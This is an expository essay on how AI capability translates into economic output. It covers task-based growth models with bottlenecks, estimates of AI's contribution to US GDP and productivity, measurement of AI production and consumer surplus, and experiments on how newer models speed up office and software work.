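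If AI can do a share s of the tasks and AI labor is unlimited, output is (1 − s)^(−2) times the human-only level. Output is 4 times that level when AI can do half the tasks, and 100 times when it can do nine tenths. The table adds two cases in which AI labor is limited.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labor 10 times the human workforce | AI labor 1,000 times the human workforce | Unlimited AI labor |
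|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 11 | 93 | 100 |
| 99% | 11 | 926 | 10,000 |

Output isn't proportional to the share of tasks in any of these columns. With unlimited AI labor, doubling the share from 10% to 20% raises output by only 27%, while doubling it from 45% to 90% raises output thirtyfold. The last tasks matter most because each remaining bottleneck then holds up a huge number of workers and machines.

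These ceilings are very sensitive to σ. If AI can do half the tasks, the ceiling is 2.7 times the human-only level at σ = 0.3 and 32 times at σ = 0.8. They also depend on displaced workers being able to do any remaining task equally well. If nobody could change tasks, the ceilings at σ = 0.5 would be 2 instead of 4 and 10 instead of 100.

### Doing many tasks and doing them cheaply

With ten AI workers for every person, output stops rising once AI can do about 91% of tasks. After that, spreading the same AI labor over more tasks doesn't help. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* applies this idea to AI research, using an equation of the same form with research output in place of GDP. It separates capability (the share of tasks AI can do) from efficiency (output per unit of compute on those tasks).

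Tadepalli objects that models with a single number for research effort let quantity replace quality without limit. In such a model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

In the task model, AI can improve by using less compute per task or by learning new tasks, and neither kind of progress can replace the other. If AI uses less compute but can't do any new tasks, the tasks only humans can do limit research output. If it learns new tasks without using less compute, the same computers have to cover more work, and research output can never exceed the combined amount of human and AI labor. With compute and staff fixed, a self-sustaining acceleration needs both to improve fast enough, and the slower one eventually determines the rate of progress.

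Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the factor of 2 needed to keep progress from slowing. Each doubling also shrinks the share of tasks only humans can do by a factor of about 2.5. At the paper's σ of 0.61, that smaller share raises the ceiling on research output about elevenfold. In 49% of the paper's simulations, both kinds of progress were fast enough to prevent a slowdown. Efficiency was the slower of the two in 80% of the simulations.

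Tadepalli warns that 49% isn't a probability, since the simulations draw on noisy historical estimates. Sources differ by a factor of ten on efficiency progress alone. The capability estimate is also weak, because nobody has a full list of research tasks. The paper instead infers the share of tasks a model can do from METR's time horizons, assuming that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. Under this assumption, each doubling of the horizon lets models do about 60% of the remaining human-only work. In reality, the boundary is much less sharp, because models often fail at tasks close to their horizon and, by definition, fail about half the time at the horizon itself.

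A system that costs a hundred times as much to run as another will contribute far less to GDP, even if both can do the same tasks.

### Jobs with many steps

In some jobs, a small gain in capability brings a much larger gain in output. Suppose a job has 20 steps, the AI has to get every one right, and errors are independent. An AI that is 95% reliable at each step completes 0.95^20, or 36%, of its jobs. Raising its reliability to 99%, a gain of about 4%, more than doubles that share to 82%.

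Output seems to have risen proportionally more than capability here, but that partly depends on how we measure capability. The same improvement reduces errors from five in a hundred steps to one, so capability measured by steps per error rose fivefold. By that measure, output rose less than proportionally, since it rose only 2.3-fold.

The rapid gains also end once nearly all the jobs succeed. Increasing the reliability of each step from 99% to 99.9% raises the success rate on 20-step jobs only from 82% to 98%, but it raises the rate on 200-step jobs from 13% to 82%. As reliability improves, longer jobs become feasible, and each length has its own period of rapid gains. Tadepalli cites a similar model that Toby Ord proposed in 2025, in which an AI system has a constant chance of failing for each unit of time that a task would take a person.

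The calculation assumes that a single mistake ruins the job. If a person can spot and correct mistakes, the gain is smaller. At 95% reliability per step, a 20-step job contains one mistake on average, and at 99% there is one in every five jobs. If fixing a mistake takes ten minutes, the improvement saves an average of eight minutes per job, and how much that matters depends on how long the rest of the work takes. The effect on GDP is also small if such jobs are a small part of the economy. If they account for 1% of GDP, a 2.3-fold increase in their output adds roughly 1%.

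### When compute can do all essential work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies an economy in which output does end up rising in proportion, though to compute rather than capability. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, is essential to continued growth. Supplementary work, which might include hospitality and literature, is valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. In the long run, AI does all kinds of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, and output approaches

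Y = a(Q + H) + N.

Q is the economy's compute, and a is the output per unit of compute. H is the contribution of people who compete with AI, measured as the compute it would take to do their work. N is what other people add through supplementary work.

Before this point, shortages of human work limit how much extra compute can raise output. A factory that doubles its computers but not its electricians can't necessarily produce twice as much. Once compute can also do the electricians' work, the economy can divide additional compute among all the tasks, and doubling compute doubles everything that growth depends on. H and N stay fixed while Q keeps growing, so output eventually grows at the same rate as compute.

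This agrees with Hulten's theorem, because payments for compute approach 100% of GDP in Restrepo's model. While their share is still lower, output rises less than proportionally with compute. For example, if Q is nine times H and N is negligible, 10% more compute raises output by 9%.

Restrepo assumes that the compute needed for each kind of work falls to some final level and then stays there. If better algorithms instead halved the compute needed for every task, output would nearly double once people's contribution to it had become small. AI capability in the sense of a benchmark score hardly enters into this, because a higher score would not raise output if the compute needed for each task stayed the same.

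The result requires AI to be able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and compute to grow without limit. It also requires competitive markets and constant returns to scale, so that doubling all the work doubles output. For physical work, Restrepo counts the energy used to run machines as part of compute. He also argues that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch, and suggests that few parents would refuse better medical care for a sick child just because an AI system provided it.

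That may be right about medicine, but the assumption has to hold for everything essential. If growth depended on a fixed amount of land, for example, doubling compute would less than double output. Restrepo's own figures also suggest the limit is a long way off. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations per second, and a human brain at 10^15 to 10^18. Even at the low end, eight billion brains have thousands of times the capacity of all the world's computers.

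### How long bottlenecks last

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, expect bottlenecks to keep growth in check for decades. They first ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some of the work. If that work makes up a share c of GDP, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − c))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software is about 2% of GDP, so unlimited software would add about 2% to output at σ = 0.5. Cognitive work that AI might take over could be a third of GDP. Making it unlimited would add 18% to output at their preferred σ of 0.3, add 50% at σ = 0.5, and more than triple output at σ = 0.75. These gains are smaller than those in the task model above, partly because displaced workers don't move to other tasks in this formula. If the unlimited work made up half of GDP, output at σ = 0.5 would double, compared with a fourfold rise in the task model.

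Jones and Tonetti then allow automation to spread and to speed up research. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and GDP per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

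Jones and Tonetti's reading of history supports the emphasis on new tasks. They estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but hadn't taken over any more tasks, US businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. That figure falls to 57% if σ is 0.1. The estimate also relies on asking ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks machines had taken over and when, which they call a "heroic measurement". They mark the paper as preliminary, and I trust the direction of the result much more than the percentage.

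*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the case for explosive growth, defined as world output rising by more than 30% in a year. The case starts with AI that can broadly substitute for human workers. An economy can use its output to build more AI workers, which it can't do with people. More AI workers produce more goods and ideas, which can be used to build still more AI workers.

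Growth then speeds up if returns to scale are strong enough. Using an existing estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that a rise in output of about 60% when machines and AI workers both double is enough. Fixed resources such as land could therefore weaken the returns considerably without preventing growth from speeding up.

A second argument for explosive growth doesn't depend on new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the hardware to run an AI worker would cost about $15,000, based on estimates of the human brain's computing power and 2023 hardware prices. If AI software were as efficient as the brain and the economy invested at least 20% of its output, as many countries already do, the AI workforce could grow fast enough for explosive growth. The weak point is the estimate of the brain's computing power, because the hardware cost is proportional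 to it.

Erdil and Besiroglu think widespread automation and explosive growth by the end of the century are about as likely as not, but they warn against much confidence in that estimate. They find that many objections are made without an estimate of how much slower growth would be. They take regulation and possible shortages of energy, land and capital more seriously.

Jones and Tonetti also get explosive growth if machines eventually do every task, and Erdil and Besiroglu's strongest arguments apply once AI can replace workers almost everywhere. So the two papers disagree mainly about the period before that, when some tasks still need people. How long that period lasts depends on σ, on how fast AI takes over new tasks, and on whether a few essential tasks prove very hard to automate.

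World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* is a useful attempt to connect capability and output. In its simplest calculation, automating just 13% of tasks is enough for explosive growth. But this assumes an elasticity of substitution of one, which rules out bottlenecks. With bottlenecks, a growing AI workforce becomes less and less useful on the tasks it can already do. The column argues that automating new tasks fast enough can make up for this.

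Explosive growth wouldn't show that output rises a fixed number of times faster than capability. Erdil and Besiroglu assume AI that can already replace workers, and in their arguments output grows because the number of copies keeps increasing. Output could therefore increase a thousandfold without any AI system becoming more capable.

### From effective compute to output in GATE

Modellers can avoid assuming proportionality by replacing the single link from capability to output with several smaller ones. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) does this in a model that users can run with their own assumptions. The model starts from effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency, and calculates how many tasks AI can do.

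In GATE, more effective compute automates no new tasks until it passes a lower threshold. Between that threshold and a higher one, each tenfold increase automates the same additional share of tasks, until AI can do them all. The number of "digital workers" on each task is the compute available to run AI divided by the compute the task requires. Human and digital workers combine in a task model with σ below one, and the resulting labor combines with physical capital and a fixed input such as land.

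The table uses GATE's equations with invented values. AI can do 10% of tasks at the lower threshold, and full automation requires a million times as much effective compute. The elasticity σ is 0.5, labor has a weight of 0.6 in output, and capital and land are fixed. For simplicity, the example assumes that digital workers are unlimited and displaced workers move freely, so the output figures are upper limits.

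| Effective compute (lower threshold = 1) | Tasks AI can do | Output (no automation = 1) | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.13 | – |
| 10 | 25% | 1.41 | 24% |
| 100 | 40% | 1.85 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 2.61 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 70% | 4.24 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 85% | 9.74 | 130% |

If output rose in proportion to effective compute, every tenfold increase in compute would raise output by 900%. Here the gain is far smaller at first, but it grows at each step, and it grows without limit as the last tasks come close to disappearing. A forecaster who estimated the elasticity from the first few rows and held it constant would badly underestimate the gains in the later rows.

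The gains would be smaller if the number of digital workers were limited, especially near full automation. They would be larger if higher output led to more investment in factories and equipment, as it does in the full model. Epoch AI also lets users assume that displaced workers never find other tasks, which makes the bottlenecks much tighter. GATE leaves out the creation of new tasks and any technological progress unrelated to AI.

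The model assumes for convenience that each tenfold increase in compute automates an equal share of tasks, and Epoch AI notes that the model would work with any other rule. The distance between the two thresholds is also very uncertain. If full automation took a thousand times the compute at the lower threshold instead of a million times, the first tenfold increase would raise output by 63% instead of 24%.

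## Why can GDP lag while AI improves quickly?

By one estimate, American AI systems produced more than twenty times as much in 2025 as in 2024, after adjusting for quality, but US GDP grew only moderately. Bottlenecks in the rest of the economy may account for much of the difference. GDP can also lag because AI gets cheaper almost as fast as it gets better, because firms need years to reorganise around a new technology, and because many people use AI for free. Whether output will catch up with capability depends on which of these matters most.

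### What AI has added to US growth so far

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost twice as fast as in the second quarter. The government had first estimated 3.4%, and the revision reflects consumer spending and stronger business investment in AI and software (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). Even in the first estimate, investment in information processing equipment was growing at 37.4% a year (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*).

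Most of this contribution comes from building AI rather than using it. A new data centre adds to GDP while crews build and equip it, even if its computers never do anything useful. Much of the equipment comes from abroad, and GDP counts only domestic production, so statisticians subtract imports from spending. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $7 billion on imported equipment, GDP rises by $3 billion.

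The national accounts do not record AI spending separately, so Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, add up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, and subtract net imports of computers and parts. These categories are broad and include ordinary office computers. According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), the three Federal Reserve economists estimate that AI spending contributed 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% growth rate in the first quarter of 2026. Net imports of computers and parts alone subtracted 0.45 points.

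Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, calculates that technology investment in the broadest sense accounted for 50% of US growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026 if imports are not subtracted. For the third quarter, Menzie Chinn calculates in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that AI-related imports, which count negatively, roughly cancelled out the contribution of AI-related investment.

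Accounting of this kind doesn't show what would have happened without the boom. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to simulate that. In the simulation, the data-centre buildout alone has raised GDP by about 0.3%. The combined effect is about 0.6% when the rise in share prices is included, because it makes shareholders richer and they spend more. Furman warns that this is just one model. The simulation covers only demand and leaves out any gains from using AI, which he thinks are starting to appear but are small and debatable.

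Gains from using AI should appear in productivity, meaning output per hour worked. *Productivity and Costs* (2026), a December release from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports that productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. Quarterly figures vary a lot, though, and the bureau's first estimate for the same quarter was 3.6%. Over the whole year, productivity rose by 2.4%. It has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the 2.2% average since 1947.

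It isn't clear that AI explains why productivity is growing faster than it did in the 2010s. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI has had only a small effect on aggregate productivity growth so far, and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They did most of their analysis in June, before the strong third quarter.

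Productivity in the information sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy as a whole, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). But when Soto and colleagues sorted industries into three groups by how much of their work AI could affect, they found that productivity trends in all three had been fairly steady. The most exposed industries do have faster productivity growth. A widening lead would be better evidence that AI is the cause, though it could have other causes too.

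The economist Erik Brynjolfsson is more confident that AI is already raising US productivity. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* summarises his argument, which rests partly on a downward revision of about 403,000 jobs and fourth-quarter GDP growth of 3.7%. If fewer people produced more, productivity must have risen. But the growth figure has not held up. The official data in Brown's article put fourth-quarter 2025 growth at 0.2%.

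### When AI gets cheaper as fast as it gets better

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate how much AI the United States produces. They use the power consumption of AI data centres and of each type of chip to calculate how many hours the chips ran. They then multiply those hours by the price of renting each type of chip to get the market value of the computing, including computing that companies do on their own chips. A separate estimate based on chip sales is roughly the same. AI companies reveal little about how they use their chips, so Korinek and McKelvey assume that half the computing goes into research and training and half into running models for users.

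Korinek and McKelvey then ask how much AI a dollar buys. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word, but a token from a good model is worth more than one from a bad model, so the comparison has to hold quality fixed. They use price data from OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, with the models grouped into tiers by benchmark performance. Each month they calculate how much the lowest price in each tier has changed since the month before. A new top tier enters their price index only in its second month, so an expensive new model doesn't register as a price rise.

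At fixed benchmark performance, the price of a token fell by about 97% a year. But models' answers also became about 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of an answer fell by 94%. A dollar therefore bought about 16 times as many answers as it had a year earlier. The computing needed to train a model to a given performance is estimated to fall by about two thirds a year.

In 2025, spending on computing rose 2.4-fold and each dollar spent on running models bought 16 times as much AI output, so users received about 39 times as much. Training output rose ninefold. The average of the two, weighted by spending, is a 24-fold increase in AI production, or growth of 2,271%.

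Korinek and McKelvey also estimate an "AI GDP". They imagine that all AI activity happens on an island, which sells AI services to the mainland, invests in its own models, and buys electricity and labor from outside. In 2025 the island would have sold services worth $164 billion and trained models worth $110 billion. Subtracting $12 billion for electricity and $11 billion for labor leaves about $250 billion, similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines. They calculated the services figure by assuming that sales were 1.5 times the cost of the computing.

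| US AI economy | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | $90 billion | $219 billion | 142% |
| Computing capacity, in Nvidia H100 chips | 3.4 million | 10.7 million | 214% |
| Quality-adjusted AI production | – | – | 2,271% |
| AI GDP at current prices | $102 billion | $251 billion | 145% |
| AI GDP at 2023 prices | $1.1 trillion | $31.2 trillion | 2,658% |

The $31 trillion in the last row is what the AI output of 2025 would have cost at the prices of 2023, when nobody would have bought anything like that amount. Although this is about the size of US GDP, it doesn't mean that AI now produces as much as the rest of the American economy.

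Volume can rise sharply while value rises modestly or falls, because value is volume times price. Suppose a firm pays $100 for 1,000 letters drafted by AI, and a year later the same letters cost $6.25. If the firm now orders 4,000 letters, it spends $25, so value has fallen by three quarters even though volume has quadrupled. The firm would have to order 16,000 letters to spend as much as before. In the American data, volume rose by more than enough to offset the fall in prices, so spending more than doubled.

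Korinek and McKelvey estimate that these improvements could have added at most 2 percentage points to US growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025. A rough calculation shows why 2,658% growth in AI output can add so little. AI GDP was only about 0.35% of US GDP in 2024. The extra AI output of 2025 is worth $2.7 trillion at 2024 prices, or about 9% of GDP, but only about $240 billion at 2025 prices, or 0.8%. The official US measure of GDP uses a Fisher index, which takes the geometric mean of the two growth factors and gives growth of about 5%. Conventional statistics already record roughly half a point of this as higher spending, and subtracting it leaves a figure close to the 4-point upper bound.

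The choice of formula matters this much only when prices change very fast. It also affects Korinek and McKelvey's production figure. A Fisher index of the 39-fold rise for users and the ninefold rise in training would give growth of about 1,750% instead of 2,271%.

Four points is an upper bound because it assumes that better AI directly raises final output. GDP counts only final goods and services, and most AI output is an input to something else. Say an insurer uses AI to process claims. If the AI becomes 16 times better at the same price but the insurer sells the same policies and pays the same staff, GDP doesn't change, however carefully statisticians measure the quality of the AI. GDP rises only if the insurer offers something more valuable, or if it needs fewer people and those people produce something elsewhere.

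The largest uncertainty, which Korinek and McKelvey themselves stress, is whether benchmark gains are economic gains at all. A small, cheap model may match last year's best model on tests but do worse at the work people want from it, in which case the true price has fallen by less than 94%. People also use very powerful models for simple jobs, and someone who wants a short email summarised gains little from a model that can solve harder physics problems. Korinek and McKelvey argue that growth would still be extraordinary even if they had somewhat overstated the quality improvements. They are probably right about the volume of AI, but it remains uncertain how much the extra volume is worth.

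AI production also isn't the same thing as broad capability (C2), because it rises when companies run more copies of an unchanged model.

Computer chips similarly improved enormously for decades while the chip industry's share of GDP stayed modest, because each generation offered the same performance at a much lower price. Official price indices missed part of the improvement, but economists who studied the productivity slowdown of the past two decades concluded that such errors were too small to explain the slowdown. Korinek and McKelvey accept this, and don't claim that errors in measuring AI are large enough today to change the headline figures much.

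They think the future may be different because chips and the internet mostly helped people work, so human time limited the gains. If AI replaces people in more jobs, buyers will compare its price with wages instead of the price of last year's model. AI prices might then fall more slowly or even rise, and growth in AI production would raise GDP more directly. Some hardware prices are already rising. Baker (2026) notes in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026, after a period of decline. This doesn't show that AI of a given quality is getting more expensive, since better algorithms can outweigh higher chip prices.

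Falling prices cause GDP to miss some output, but they can also mean that economic value is no longer rising in proportion to AI capability. If better AI helps a hospital treat more patients and the statistics miss it, better price indices could include the missing output. But if the price falls and buyers have little use for more, the extra AI output is worth less than the earlier output, and correcting the statistics won't change that. Value will keep lagging capability for as long as AI improves mainly at work that people want only a limited amount of.

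### Firms have to reorganise first

Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, according to Carollo and colleagues. Even those that use it more may see little benefit at first. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains why a technology with many uses can make productivity look worse before it looks better. To benefit from it, firms have to redesign their processes, retrain staff and develop new products. This work is an investment, because it costs money now and pays off later, but national accounts mostly don't record it as one.

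Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit a year, and it assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity falls by 10%. If statisticians counted the redesign as output worth ten units, measured productivity wouldn't change. Two years later, all 100 employees are back at their usual work and produce 120 units. Measured productivity has risen by a third, from 0.9 to 1.2 units per employee, but part of that gain is a return on the unrecorded investment in the redesign. On a graph, measured productivity first dips below its true path and then rises above it, forming a J shape.

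The correction is considerable for earlier computer technology. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated total factor productivity, the part of output that measured work and capital don't explain. When they included unrecorded investment tied to computer hardware and software, it was 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. In their 2018 working paper, they used a slightly wider set of investments and found a gap of 11.3% at the end of 2004. The gap widened by only about 0.3% a year between those dates, far too little to hide an explosion in output. They found the effect of AI was still small at that time, but growing.

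Renting AI through the cloud makes such investment harder to see. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, point out that a firm may pay for cloud computing to build something lasting, such as a model adapted to its own documents. Accountants usually treat the payment as a running cost. If they record a $1 million investment this way, GDP is $1 million too low. Better bookkeeping would correct the GDP figure without any change in the economy. But Bontadini and colleagues also find signs that firms haven't invested enough in reorganisation, and in that case the output doesn't exist yet.

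More time may not be enough for GDP to catch up. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) argue in *Position* that adopting AI doesn't guarantee higher productivity. They say the result also depends on who decides how staff use AI, how well staff can do the work without it, how fast they learn, whether they have reasons to use it properly, and whether the organisation can change its goals. An employee who drafts reports twice as fast adds little if managers still want the same number of reports.

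Cho and colleagues express two of these influences, the chain of command and incentives, as fractions that reduce the effective amount of AI expertise in a firm. If both are 0.7, only 49% of the expertise takes effect. Their argument is conceptual and doesn't show how large such losses are in practice. The losses would break proportionality only if the fractions changed, for instance because each new generation of AI required a deeper reorganisation than the last.

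Suppose output would be proportional to AI capability if firms could adopt AI at once, but they need three years. If capability grows by 50% a year, it rises 3.4-fold during the delay, so output is always about 30% of what current AI would allow. Output also grows by 50% a year, so the two remain proportional. If capability growth then speeds up to 100% a year, capability rises eightfold in three years, and that share falls to 12.5%. A constant delay therefore disturbs the proportion when capability accelerates, which is the case that matters most to people who model self-sustaining acceleration.

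Slow adoption may thus only delay the rise in output. But the J-curve is not evidence that a boom is coming, because we would expect weak productivity figures early in a great transformation and also if AI never raises productivity much. Soto and colleagues say the lack of a large effect by 2026 doesn't rule out later gains, and suggest watching whether the most exposed industries pull further ahead.

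### Benefits that people don't pay for

GDP values things at what people pay for them, so it leaves out consumer surplus, the difference between what people would have been willing to pay and what they paid. A free chatbot can bring its users a large surplus and add almost nothing to GDP. It can even lower GDP for a while if it replaces paid advisers who find no other work. Brookings' *Counting AI* also describes AI features that companies build into office software without raising the price. These features save users time, but much of the benefit doesn't appear as higher measured output.

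Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimated this surplus in *What is Generative AI Worth?* by surveying about 1,900 American users in March 2026. They asked each user whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, for one month in exchange for a single, randomly chosen amount between $1 and $500. They used the share who accepted at each price to work out how much compensation users would need on average. This figure is already net of any subscription fee, because someone who gives up the tools also saves the fee.

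The average was $124.50 a month, up from $98 in July 2025. Multiplying this by 115 million users and twelve months gives a surplus of $172 billion a year, compared with $116 billion in 2025. The surplus had reached $183 billion by July 2026, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's updates page, *What is generative AI worth?* Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues put worldwide consumer revenue from the main AI tools at only about $14 billion in 2025.

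A minority of enthusiastic users accounts for most of the estimated $172 billion surplus. Half of all users would have given up AI for a month for about $11, and if everyone valued it at that amount, the surplus would be $16 billion. The estimate also depends heavily on the highest offer, because 12% of people refused even $500. Judging by the reported mean and median, the average would have been about $65 with a maximum offer of $200, and about $200 with a maximum of $1,000. People answering a hypothetical question may also ask for more than they would accept in practice. The trend is more reliable than the level, since the same biases probably affect every survey.

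Even taken at face value, the surplus is too small to explain why GDP hasn't kept up with AI. It amounts to about 0.6% of US GDP, and it grew by $67 billion in a year, so counting all of it in GDP would raise the growth rate by about 0.2 percentage points.

GDP measures market production rather than well-being, so it leaves out the benefits people get from free services for as long as those services stay free. Even if statisticians counted these benefits, they wouldn't be proportional to AI capability. Between March and July 2026, AI companies released better models, but the average user valued AI slightly less. The total value grew only because more people were using AI.

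## How much has output risen as models improved?

In the best experiment so far, people worked slightly faster with newer AI models, with a year of progress cutting the time they needed for short office tasks by about 8%. Over a more recent year, Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold, while most executives in a large survey saw no effect of AI on their own firms. These figures imply very different elasticities of output to AI capability because each concerns a different kind of output.

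### An experiment with 13 models

Most studies compare people who use AI with people who don't. To learn how output responds to capability, researchers have to compare people who use better and worse models. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, did this with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, most recruited through an online research platform. Merali randomly assigned each participant one of 13 language models or no AI. Participants then did work typical of their profession, such as revising a financial report, evaluating a supplier's contract or making presentation slides. A task took 26 minutes on average and paid $15, plus $15 more if expert graders gave the result at least 5 out of 7.

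Base pay per minute, which depends on speed, was 81% higher with AI than without, and the average grade rose from 3.3 to 3.9. The differences between models were smaller. Participants whose model came out a year later needed about 8% less time. Those whose model had ten times the training compute needed about 6% less, but a gap that large would arise by chance about three times in ten even if compute made no difference. Merali attributes 56% of the yearly gain to compute and 44% to better algorithms and other progress, but this split is little more than a guess because it relies on the imprecise compute figure.

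The 8% also has a weakness, because Merali's analysis treats people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Unless the analysis separately accounts for having any AI, part of the 8% reflects the difference between having AI and not having it rather than progress between models.

Taken at face value, the result means that each ECI point let people do roughly 0.6% to 1% more tasks per hour. An 8% saving in time lets people do about 9% more tasks per hour, and the best ECI score rose by roughly 8 to 14 points a year while these models were coming out.

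The gains depended on the type of task. On analysis and writing, each year of progress cut task time by 10.7%. On tasks that involved several steps with other software, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the estimate was 4.8%, which Merali couldn't distinguish from zero. But participants had only a text chatbot with limited access to tools. Current AI agents can operate such software, so the 4.8% figure is probably out of date.

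People who used AI got a grade of about 4.35 for quality, whichever model they had. Merali also had the models do the analysis and writing tasks alone, and graders marked this work in the same way. The models' average grade rose by half a point with each tenfold increase in training compute, and the best models scored above 6. This means that people made the strong models' work worse, although they improved the work of weak ones.

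Participants could have earned the bonus more often by handing in a strong model's answer unchanged. The experiment doesn't show why they didn't, but they may have given the model only part of the task or not recognised that its draft was better than their own. Quality clearly rose with model capability when the models worked alone, but stayed about the same when a person was in charge.

### Why time saved isn't output gained

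Suppose AI makes someone five times as fast at tasks that take up a tenth of their day. How much more they achieve overall depends on what they do with the time they save. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, works this out with standard demand theory. If s is the share of time that the tasks took before AI, g is the speedup and σ is the elasticity of substitution between these tasks and the person's other work, then AI multiplies output by

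((1 − s) + s × g^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1)).

This assumes that people divide their time to get the most out of it. The table shows Cunningham's results for a fivefold speedup, depending on whether the tasks took 10% of the day before AI or take 10% now.

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if the tasks took 10% of time before AI | Gain if they take 10% of time now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 26% |
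| 1 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 40% | 9% |

The columns run in opposite directions because people change what they work on. When the elasticity σ is 2, people move towards tasks that AI has made fast. If a task fills 10% of their day now, it filled only about 2% before AI sped it up, because it was slow and they could easily do something else. A researcher who sees only how people use AI today, and doesn't know σ, can therefore be wrong by a factor of four.

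Cunningham considers a case from his own work in which he spends five minutes a day on literature reviews with ChatGPT that would have taken him eight hours without it. He seems to be doing 16 hours of work in an 8-hour day. If he also spent five minutes a day on such reviews before ChatGPT, σ is 1, and the formula gives a gain of about 5%. If σ is 2, the gain is about 1%. He suspects that AI mostly speeds him up on tasks he wouldn't otherwise have spent time on, which would put his real gain far below a doubling.

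A METR (2026) note on task substitution defines three measures of how much AI helps. Suppose an engineer spends half of an 8-hour day writing documents and half writing code changes that take an hour each. AI then halves the time for a code change, and the engineer still divides the day equally between the two tasks.

- The old day's work, four documents and four code changes, now takes six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%.
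- The new day's work, four documents and eight code changes, would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50%.
- The gain in value lies between the two. It is 41% if the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times code changes.

If a code change took five hours and AI cuts that to one, the three figures become 67%, 200% and 124%. The range widens as the speedup varies more between tasks. METR calls work that people do only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". If a Cadillac cost as much as a Toyota, many Toyota drivers would buy one, but they wouldn't be better off by the full difference in the old prices.

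The problem affects estimates for the whole economy. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) used conversations with Claude to estimate that Claude raises productivity by about 17%. They found that people regularly use Claude for about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and that it cuts the time for a task by 80%. METR thinks the result is probably too high, because people bring Claude the translations and memos that it speeds up most, and the estimate applies the same speedup to all their translating and memo-writing.

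Merali's projection that better models could raise US productivity by about 20% over a decade also depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution. Merali multiplies the share of work that AI affects (19.9%), labor's share of costs (57%) and an average productivity gain of 175%. Under Cunningham's formula, this multiplication is correct only if σ is 2. With the same inputs, the projected gain falls to 12% if σ is 1 and to 10% if σ is 0.5. Most estimates of σ between industries are below 1.

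### Software developers

METR's first experiment found that AI slowed programmers down, although programming is the work AI might be expected to speed up most. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. On average, the developers overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points.

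In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second experiment with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. This time AI appeared to save time.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

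Both intervals from the second experiment include zero, and METR considers its data only very weak evidence of how much the effect has grown. By then, many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he or she avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The experiment therefore left out many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse.

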